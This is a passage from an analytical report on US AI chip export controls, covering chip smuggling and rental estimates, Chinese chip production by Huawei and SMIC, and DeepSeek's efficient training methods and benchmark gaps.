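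SemiAnalysis keeps much of its evidence for paying customers. Its most striking public statistic is that China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. But China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, so an ordinary server that passes legally through Malaysia would produce the same mismatch. The prices are stronger evidence of smuggling. Servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is what AI servers cost. The firm estimates that this trade will be worth at least $11 billion in 2026. If that is right, smuggling has grown since the period the other estimates cover.

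### A large share of a small total

By the end of 2025, the leading chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide. China's 2.8 million is 14% of that, and the chips physically in China are 9%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' legal holdings at just over 5% of the world total, not counting smuggled or rented chips. That share is smaller than that of any one of the biggest American cloud companies, and it has been falling.

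Companies in Europe, Japan and the Gulf own some of the other 17 million or so H100-equivalents, so American companies have at most about six times as much compute as Chinese ones. Without the smuggled and rented chips, that maximum would be nearly 14 times. Leakage has more than halved the American advantage, which is a serious failure for a policy meant to make the lead as large as possible. But American companies still have several times as much compute, and the January 2026 rule requires only that China not overtake the United States.

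According to Epoch, the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were about 3% of the world's compute and about as much as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time. Critics of the controls can fairly say that smugglers supplied China with a frontier laboratory's worth of chips, and defenders can fairly reply that the United States and its allies have dozens of times more.

The leaked share is a poor measure of whether the controls work, because it depends on how much compute China gets legally. If the United States let Nvidia sell freely to China, nobody would need to smuggle its chips. The leaked share would fall towards zero while China's total AI compute rose.

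Smuggling is better compared with what Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. Jensen Huang valued China's AI market at $50 billion in 2025. That would buy 1.1 million of the newest chips at the roughly $45,000 each that Megaspeed paid, or about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. This is as much as China's total stock at the end of the year, including what it rented. Epoch's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 is 480,000 H100-equivalents, about a sixth of what the $50 billion would buy. The true fraction may be higher, because Huang has an interest in making the lost market sound large and his figure covered more than one company's chips. Even if the market was half the size he suggested, smugglers replaced only about a third of it.

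The stock outside China is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the compute sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It also estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, more than all the chips Zakaria counted inside China nine months earlier. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that American companies will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. At 2.5 H100s each, this would be about 17 million H100-equivalents. China's leaked chips will soon be a much smaller part of the world total unless the leak grows as fast as the industry. SemiAnalysis's trade figures suggest that the leak has been growing.

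### What Chinese buyers pay

Epoch found that smuggled chips may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. In one reported case, servers that cost about $50 million sold for $103 million. In another, the price rose much less, from $180 million to $230 million. Chinese companies would pay roughly what everyone else pays if they could get as many American chips as they wanted.

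A company with a fixed budget gets half to two-thirds as many chips at one and a half to two times the price. The chips also come without Nvidia's support, which should make them worth less. So the controls were still limiting supply in 2024 and 2025, when reporters collected most of these prices.

A premium on smuggled chips shows that supply is short, but not that American policy is the only cause. After Washington allowed H20 sales to resume in July 2025, the Chinese government restricted imports of the chip. Beijing's policy, which aims to create customers for Huawei, may be part of the reason a company pays double for a smuggled Blackwell.

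The premium is also poor evidence about renting. Some buyers paid double for chips in China while others rented similar ones in Malaysia. Those who paid double presumably wanted to keep their data at home or feared losing access to rented chips. If the new remote-access rule works, Chinese companies should start paying more than other customers for an hour on the same chip. If they don't, the rule is probably not restricting them much.

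### Making chips harder to smuggle or rent

The first reactions to the November rule suggest that the government can cut off many rented chips, which it could never do with copies of PGP. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Super Micro told customers there that they could not ship servers already ordered. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have put loans for such projects on hold.

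All this happened within weeks, before the deadline for existing contracts. Some of it may be caution that fades once companies understand the rule. It will also hurt customers in those countries who have nothing to do with China.

The rule has a legal weakness because it controls the sale of chips, not their rental. Operators who already serve large Chinese customers must get a licence by mid-February or "face future export restrictions", as Morrison Foerster quote the rule. That threat is much stronger for companies that want next year's chips than for those that don't. The lawyers also call some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can also legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

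The Remote Access Security Act would deal with this by giving the government direct authority over remote access. It had not become law by early December 2026, when Nanos and colleagues listed it among the measures still to come. Cloud companies would have to find out who their customers really are, which would be difficult. Zakaria asked all four major American providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would tell him. He wants mandatory customer checks, which the Biden administration proposed in January 2024, though he accepts that they raise privacy and legal liability problems. The checks would also have to cover a large market, since about 9 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents are available to rent, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* On Zakaria's figures, Chinese companies use about one in nine of those available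 to rent.

The main technical proposal against smuggling is to make chips report roughly where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. Singapore is about 2,600 kilometres from Shenzhen, so even at the speed of light a signal takes at least 17 milliseconds to make the round trip. If a chip that should be in Singapore answers a server there in 5 milliseconds, it cannot be in Shenzhen. Its owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer without stealing the secret key that identifies it and putting the key in another device. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, but the missing replies would give inspectors a reason to visit.

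The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have some such safeguard within a year of the act becoming law. The bill lets the Commerce Department choose the method, and in the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, "periodic" inspections would be enough. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice so that companies can't prepare for them. Rehman admits having no legal experience, but the point is a good one, given the allegation that the Super Micro defendants deceived auditors. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long. If the bill passes this month, Nvidia could sell another year's worth of chips before the requirement applied, and the requirement would not affect chips already in China.

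The chip industry has opposed the bill, but Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that tracking was technically feasible, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised by Newsroom America. *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) reports that the company expanded its export-control programmes on 30 November, days before Huang testified to the Senate.

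The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also has to act on what the checks find. It was slow to blacklist Megaspeed, and the November rule gives it five more countries and a rental market to watch. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), was surprised by the rule's origins: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Location checks would help a small agency most, since its inspectors could use them to decide which data centres to visit first.

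Political support for enforcement could also fade. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* contrasts strict enforcement with trading the controls away in deals with China, and says a policy between the two is more likely than either.

Congress is close to acting on export controls and has been negotiating the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Negotiators expected to release the final text within days. Opponents include the former congressman Todd Tiahrt, who argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the additions would harm the American chip industry. China's government has called the measures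 a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

One of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The ban could also make smuggling more profitable. In the three months after the government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, smugglers brought at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China, according to the Financial Times report that both Zakaria and Epoch use.

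## Chinese-made chips: production and market data

Aqib Zakaria estimates that about half of the AI compute in China at the end of 2025 came from chips sold by Chinese companies, mainly Huawei. Critics of the controls see a repeat of what happened with encryption, because the US government has again kept American companies out of a market and foreign companies have taken the customers. Whether they are right depends on how many of these chips China can make itself, and whether it would have made fewer if Nvidia had been free to sell there.

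### From design to finished chip

Manufacturing holds China back sooner than chip design does, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026). The software for programming the chips is a weaker point, and Huawei's version, CANN, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia's chips.

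A factory then prints the design onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer, and cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, cannot buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it uses an older type that prints coarser lines. To make finer lines, it has to print some layers in several passes, each of which takes time and can introduce errors. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Similar chips take about three months at TSMC.

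SMIC also gets fewer working dies from each wafer. Yield, the share of dies that work, falls exponentially with die area because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch's example, if 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone dies worked, the same defect density would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. By the same formula, yield would be about 18% for the dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, and 35% for the smaller dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. That would explain why Huawei made them smaller. But the 70% is an assumption, and chipmakers can often save a flawed die by switching off the damaged part, so SMIC's real yields may be quite different.

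An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, made by stacking memory chips, as well as the logic dies that do the calculating. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, plans to start producing an advanced type called HBM3E even though only 20% to 30% of what it makes is usable, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). The usable share is about 70% at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. In tests, CXMT's product performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

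The last step is packaging, in which a company mounts the logic and memory close together on a base with thousands of tiny wires. China is good at this. Firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have done it for foreign customers for decades.

### Huawei's stock of foreign parts

Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in China in 2025, according to IDC data in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). Epoch's estimate is almost the same. But many of these chips were only partly Chinese-made. TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Particle News' *Teardowns find TSMC and Samsung parts in Huawei AI chips*.

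US rules barred TSMC from making such dies for Huawei, so Huawei obtained them through an intermediary, Sophgo. Epoch puts the purchases in 2024 at about $500 million. Particle News cites an estimate that Huawei accumulated nearly 3 million dies before TSMC discovered where one of them had gone and stopped supplying Sophgo. Each 910C contains two dies, so 3 million would be enough for up to 1.5 million chips, nearly twice Huawei's output in 2025. Huawei had also stockpiled memory. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in the last months of 2024, just before US controls on it took effect.

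The 2025 output is therefore poor evidence that the controls have created a self-sufficient industry. It mostly reflects how many chips Huawei could assemble from parts it bought before officials closed gaps in the controls.

Epoch expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, using up the stockpile. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to make the same number. Epoch's breakdown is uncertain, but it shows how much production still depends on foreign memory.

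| Huawei chip | Estimated output, 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign memory |

Fewer than one in six of these chips would have high-bandwidth memory made in China. Huawei designed the 950PR around slower memory and sells it mainly for processing a user's question, which depends less on memory speed than generating the answer does. The smuggling figures are the least reliable, since Epoch inferred them from unusual revenue jumps at two distributors of Samsung's products.

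Analysts disagree about what limits Chinese production most. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck for Huawei. It estimated SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027, and that Ascend chips would need at most 20,000 of them. In July 2026, Liang and Li still described SMIC's capacity as the immediate constraint. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026* notes that Cambricon has to compete for SMIC's wafers with Huawei, which also needs them for phones. Epoch thinks the main problem is memory. That seems right for Huawei, because CXMT would be unlikely to start a production line that wastes at least seven chips in ten if its customers could easily get memory elsewhere. Smaller companies may be short of both.

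Chinese chipmakers cannot meet demand. Huawei admitted in September 2026 that its supply was falling short (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). SMIC expects shortages to last through 2027 (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*). Reuters reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller chip designers have raised their prices by 20% to 50% as memory has become more expensive.

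### How far behind Huawei is

In 8-bit operations, Huawei's best AI chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which started shipping in 2022. In 4-bit operations, which developers increasingly use to run models, Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT.

Nvidia also makes about four times as many chips. Epoch estimates that it will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei 880,000, less than 4% as much. Epoch also thinks Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI compute that Chinese companies produce, so China's total would be roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents, still under 5% of Nvidia's.

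Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, which matters more for some work. The 950DT has half the B300's bandwidth, and if it also costs half as much, as Epoch assumes, a buyer gets the same bandwidth per dollar. Nobody outside Huawei seems to know the actual price. Epoch assumes $20,000, but Huawei reportedly expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue, which would average only $8,000 per chip across 1.5 million chips. Most of those chips are weaker models, though.

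Jensen Huang argues that China can make up for slower chips by connecting more of them, and Huawei is good at this. Its current system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and the company plans one with 8,192. On paper, the planned system would equal about 4,100 H100s. But distant chips in a system that large have to share links that may be congested, and Huawei has not published measurements of how much this slows them down. Building bigger systems also doesn't increase the number of chips China has.

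Whether the gap is closing depends on the measure. Epoch's projections compare Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable high-bandwidth memory | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute for each gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | About 200 times | About 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

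CXMT is adding capacity quickly, but Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's, which offsets most of the gain. The ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's halves, but the absolute gap grows, with Nvidia making nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028 and Huawei about 1 million. Huawei will make almost that many in 2026 by using its stockpile and the slower memory. To grow much faster, Huawei would have to smuggle in more memory or keep using the slower kind.

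Long forecasts like this can easily be wrong. In Epoch's most optimistic case, Chinese memory production grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Peddie reports that Huawei has moved up the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters. This could narrow the performance gap for a while, but it does not give Huawei any more memory.

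In 1999, foreign companies that couldn't buy strong American encryption had hundreds of foreign products to choose from, which were about as good on average, but a Chinese company that can't buy a B300 today gets a much slower chip and may have to wait for it.

### The 41% market share

IDC counted about 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025. Nvidia shipped 2.2 million, or 55%, and AMD shipped 4%. Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million, or 41%. Huawei shipped the most among them, followed by Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, with 265,000, and then Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin, with about 116,000 each.

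Critics often contrast Nvidia's 55% share, which is IDC's figure, with the 95% that Nvidia itself claims to have had before the controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. The two figures may not measure the same market, but the fall was large and has continued. Huang has since said that Nvidia's share in China has dropped to zero. Huawei's Eric Xu says that Ascends now outsell Nvidia's chips there, though Huawei concedes that the figures are hard to collect, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

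These shares are a poor measure of what Chinese industry can do, because they also depend on how many chips Nvidia and AMD sell in China. Suppose Chinese companies can make 1.65 million chips a year, however many the two American companies sell. If the American companies sell 2.36 million in China, the Chinese share is 41%. That share rises to 100% if Washington stops the American sales altogether, and falls to 14% if they reach 10 million.

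IDC's count also treats weak and strong chips equally, and it leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The number of Chinese chips also depends on the definition. The Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million "high-end" AI accelerators in 2026, up 136%. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, little more than half of IDC's figure. DIGITIMES expects Chinese vendors to have about 13% of the world market in 2026, much more than their share of computing power.

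### Beijing's limits on foreign chips and tools

The Chinese government has also restricted Nvidia's sales. In 2025 local governments built many new AI computing centres, often with implicit instructions to buy Chinese chips. In July 2026 officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they applied for approval and explained how many they needed and why. The total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Zafar (2026) reports in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* that Chinese companies had asked for more than twice as many.

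Companies could use the H200s only to train models and had to run the finished models on Chinese chips, according to the South Korean news site iNews24 (2026). Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company had an American licence for up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

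By then Washington had approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China. In mid-2026 Beijing therefore restricted this class of chip more tightly than Washington did. This complicates Huang's case for winning back Chinese customers by relaxing the American rules. He could answer that Beijing would be less wary of American chips if Washington had not cut off the supply first.

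Beijing has a similar policy for chipmaking equipment. In December 2025 Reuters reported that officials were requiring companies seeking to build or expand chip factories to show that at least half of their new equipment would be Chinese. The government had not published the rule, and officials applied it less strictly to advanced production lines because Chinese suppliers could not yet provide all the machines. The rule guarantees customers for Chinese toolmakers, much as the limits on the H200 do for Huawei.

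### Would China have made its own chips anyway?

Critics say the American controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, writes that sanctions gave SMIC a captive market. SMIC's factories were running at 93.7% of capacity, and the company was raising prices. Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, published by the Chinese state-owned Global Times, credits tighter American controls and surging demand with accelerating China's drive for self-sufficiency.

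Some company results that critics could cite have other explanations. CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was seven times that of a year earlier, but its chief executive attributed this to higher production and high prices during a memory shortage. SMIC's co-chief executive said that demand for AI-related chips had pushed revenue above its forecast, but the examples he gave were specialty memory, controllers and a type of chip often used to manage power, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. Such chips can be used in AI servers with either American or Chinese processors.

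Defenders reply that China set up its first national chip fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority in its "Made in China 2025" plan a year later. Huawei first released CANN in 2018, four years before the AI chip controls. China was trying to replace American chips before the controls forced it to. But if Nvidia had 95% of the market before the controls, years of subsidies had won Chinese AI chipmakers very few customers. The early plans better explain why Huawei had a chip to sell in 2022 than why customers bought it.

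One way to separate the two explanations is to ask whether state spending grew faster than it would have without the controls. The second national chip fund, in 2019, was 47% larger than the first. At that growth rate, the third would have been about 300 billion yuan, but it was 344 billion. The chip controls could have caused the extra 44 billion, but two earlier funds are too few to establish a reliable trend. The second fund may also have been larger because Washington had blacklisted Huawei a few months earlier.

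A better test would be whether China is just as eager to replace products that the United States does not control. If it is, the controls cannot be the main reason for its efforts. For example, Chinese companies can still import hybrid bonders, machines that join dies face to face, and China's share of sales at the leading Dutch maker, Besi, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Yet the Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled its own hybrid bonder in March 2026. This supports the controls' defenders, although Naura's customers may expect Washington to restrict the foreign machines next.

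Chinese companies' choices support the critics. When Beijing offered them a limited number of H200s, they asked for more than twice as many, even though the chip was two years old and Huawei had newer ones. Without American controls, they would presumably have bought far more from Nvidia and less from Huawei, unless Beijing had stopped them. Monthly orders from before, during and after the 2025 halt in H20 sales would show how quickly they switched, but these are not public. Nor are dated copies of Beijing's instructions to buy Chinese chips, which would help to show whether officials were reacting to Washington or following an earlier plan.

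The controls probably brought Huawei many of its customers, but new customers can't increase production much while Huawei is short of memory and already sells everything it can make. For now, the extra demand mainly raises prices. The critics' argument is stronger over a longer period, because higher profits can pay for new factories, and developers who have to use Ascends will find faults in Huawei's CANN software and help fix them. Epoch expects this to improve CANN but says the process has barely begun.

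Relaxing the controls might not reverse the shift to Chinese chips. Industry observers quoted by Ma call it irreversible, whether Washington tightens or loosens its rules. The claim appeared in a state newspaper, which has an obvious reason to print it, but Beijing's cap on H200 purchases supports it.

### Controls on chipmaking equipment

The chipmaking machines that Chinese factories can get will determine how much of the extra demand they can eventually meet. Foreign encryption developers in the 1990s faced no similar limit, because they needed only an ordinary computer to write a rival program.

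Epoch expects SMIC to remain at roughly the 5-nanometre level until at least the end of the decade, because it cannot buy advanced lithography machines and China is unlikely to produce its own before 2030. TSMC aims to start making 1.6-nanometre chips by 2028. Until 2030, TSMC's best process should fit about twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC's. The controls also deny CXMT some of the most advanced equipment, which makes it harder for the company to improve its memory chips.

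Huawei plans to get around the lithography problem by stacking logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Its first use is in a 2026 phone chip, for which Huawei reports 54% more transistors in the same area and 41% lower power use. Stacking AI chips will be much harder because they are larger and produce far more heat. Huawei does not plan to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to stack more advanced dies.

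The biggest gap in the equipment controls is also here. Most of the machines for aligning and bonding two layers are free of American restrictions. Stacking three or more layers requires vertical connections through the silicon, and American rules cover much of the equipment for making them. The United States could restrict the bonding machines too, but it would need help from the Dutch and Austrian governments because the main suppliers are Dutch and Austrian.

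Equipment controls therefore affect what a ban on chip sales achieves. As long as Chinese factories lack the machines to expand, Huawei can replace only a small part of what Nvidia would have sold, and China has less compute. If the factories get those machines, or learn to do without them, the ban will protect Huawei from its strongest competitor just as Huawei becomes able to supply the market.

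## Efficient models: what developers' reports and model comparisons show

A developer that cannot get enough chips can try to train a good model with fewer. DeepSeek became the standard example when it released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 a month later. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. DeepSeek offered it at about 4% of the cost of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025).

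Investors had assumed that the best models required enormous spending on chips, but DeepSeek reported that training V3 had cost only $5.6 million. On 27 January 2025 the Nasdaq index fell by more than 3%. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, puts the loss in American technology stocks at $1 trillion. Critics of the chip controls concluded that the policy had achieved little or even backfired.

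### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek calculated the cost of training V3 in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It multiplied the hours its Nvidia H800s spent on each stage of training by $2, its assumed hourly rental price for an H800.

| Stage of training | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
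| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, in which it learns to give useful answers | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which would supply that many hours in about 57 days. The $5.6 million total is the rental value of one successful training run. Buying 2,048 chips at Megaspeed's average price of $34,000 each would cost about $70 million. DeepSeek said the total excludes its earlier research and the trial runs that helped it choose the design, algorithms and data. Comparing the total with an American company's whole AI budget is misleading, but DeepSeek did not make that comparison in its report.

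Some people suspected that DeepSeek had used more chips than it admitted, but Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) called this unsubstantiated. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checked DeepSeek's figure using standard formulas that predict the compute a model needs from its size and the amount of text it learns from. The result was about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. The company had other chips, including 10,000 A100s that RAND says it acquired before the controls, and it may have used some of them for the experiments it left out of its reported total.

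V3 is weak evidence that the controls leaked. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 in China until October 2023, and Chinese customers bought about 116,000 of them. V3 needed 2,048, less than 2% of that total. RAND argues that if officials had banned the H800 sooner, DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, which have less than a sixth of the H100's processing power. That would have inconvenienced DeepSeek but hardly stopped it, because about 13,700 H20s have the raw processing power of 2,048 H800s, and Chinese companies went on to buy 1.5 million H20s.

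### How DeepSeek saved compute

V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek divided much of the model into small networks called experts, and a router inside the model picks a few of them for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, lets a model store a lot of knowledge without using all of it in every calculation.

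If the router keeps picking the same experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusted the router after every training step, making it slightly less likely to pick overloaded experts and slightly more likely to pick underused ones.

DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but faster for chips to process. It trained V3 to predict more than one token ahead, which improved its test results. And it compressed V3's stored record of the text already processed, which mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run.

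The method most relevant to export controls was DeepSeek's scheduling of work so that chips could calculate while data travelled between them. Chips that hold different experts have to exchange results constantly, and the H800's main handicap was the speed of its links, which Nvidia had reduced to satisfy the 2022 rule.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta that performed about as well as V3 or worse. Meta used 30.84 million hours on H100s, 11 times as many as DeepSeek used on H800s. V3's mixture of experts can explain almost all of that difference, because Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses, and learned from a similar amount of text. An hour on an H800 therefore produced about as much useful calculation for DeepSeek as an hour on an H100 did for Meta, which means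 DeepSeek's engineers had largely worked around the weakness in the H800 that American officials had relied on.

### Chinese models in 2026

Despite its efficiency savings, DeepSeek used more compute to pre-train its next major model. According to the company's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger version, V4-Pro, uses 49 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion. Training compute is roughly proportional to the parameters used per token multiplied by the number of training tokens, so V4-Pro's pre-training took about three times as much compute as V3's. When working with a million tokens of text, however, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation for each new token that DeepSeek's previous model needed, and 10% of the memory for the text already processed.

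Other Chinese companies kept using H800s long after American sales had stopped. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that Baidu trained ERNIE 4.5 on 2,016 of them and that MiniMax used 512 for three weeks to train its M1 model to reason. Moonshot reportedly rents banned Nvidia servers inside China.

DeepSeek is moving towards Huawei's chips, starting with running finished models, which is easier than training them. In December 2026 it released the code it uses to run its V4.1-Flash model on the chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In June, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that engineers had refined a DeepSeek model on Huawei chips, but that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

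DeepSeek now plans to train its next major model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend 950s, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, calls this a crucial test of a Chinese alternative to Nvidia. DeepSeek describes the plan as its biggest gamble, according to Huxiu's *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026). The difficulty is to keep some ten thousand chips communicating quickly and to recover when one fails. Huxiu expects the full results no earlier than 2028.

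DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in an interview published in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, wrote in October that DeepSeek still "cannot buy the compute it needs". The company also charges double at busy times, a policy that DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) compares to electricity markets. This suggests it has too few chips to serve everyone at once, although a company with plenty of chips might also want to spread out demand.

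### How far behind Chinese models are

DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro trailed the best models by about three to six months on reasoning tests, where it scored slightly below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports a gap of about eight months, based on an April 2026 evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both organizations have an interest in the result, since DeepSeek sells the model and CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls. But they also used different tests. DeepSeek's estimate was for reasoning, while CAISI combined results from several fields.

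Later comparisons vary much more. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Analysts quoted in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought it could narrow the gap to "weeks". *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* (Cross, 2026) reports that K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and that this was three points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at about a fifth of the cost.

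British and American government testers assessed K3's hacking ability in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). A model can evidently come close on a general index and remain far behind at a particular skill. BIS gives cyber-espionage as one reason for the November 2026 rule, so the hacking result is better evidence than the general index of whether the controls are serving their purpose.

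Some widely quoted figures give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. These percentages cannot be converted into months, and they shrink as tests become too easy. If one model scores 94% and another 97%, they differ by three points, but the weaker model makes twice as many mistakes.

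The trend could also reverse. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, and listed export controls among the causes. Estimates of the lag range from a few weeks to nine months. CAISI's estimate of eight months is the best supported because it comes from testing one model in several fields, but it covers only publicly released models, so it excludes any lead American companies have in unreleased ones.

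### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

Two days after the Nasdaq fell, Brookings argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress. Chinese engineers had to find better methods for problems that American companies could solve by buying more chips. Once China could make its own advanced chips, it would have both efficient algorithms and plenty of computing power.

DeepSeek's scheduling method supports this argument, because engineers with faster links would have needed it less. Even the Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the controls, says in *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) that the controls forced DeepSeek to search for ways to make the most of its hardware.

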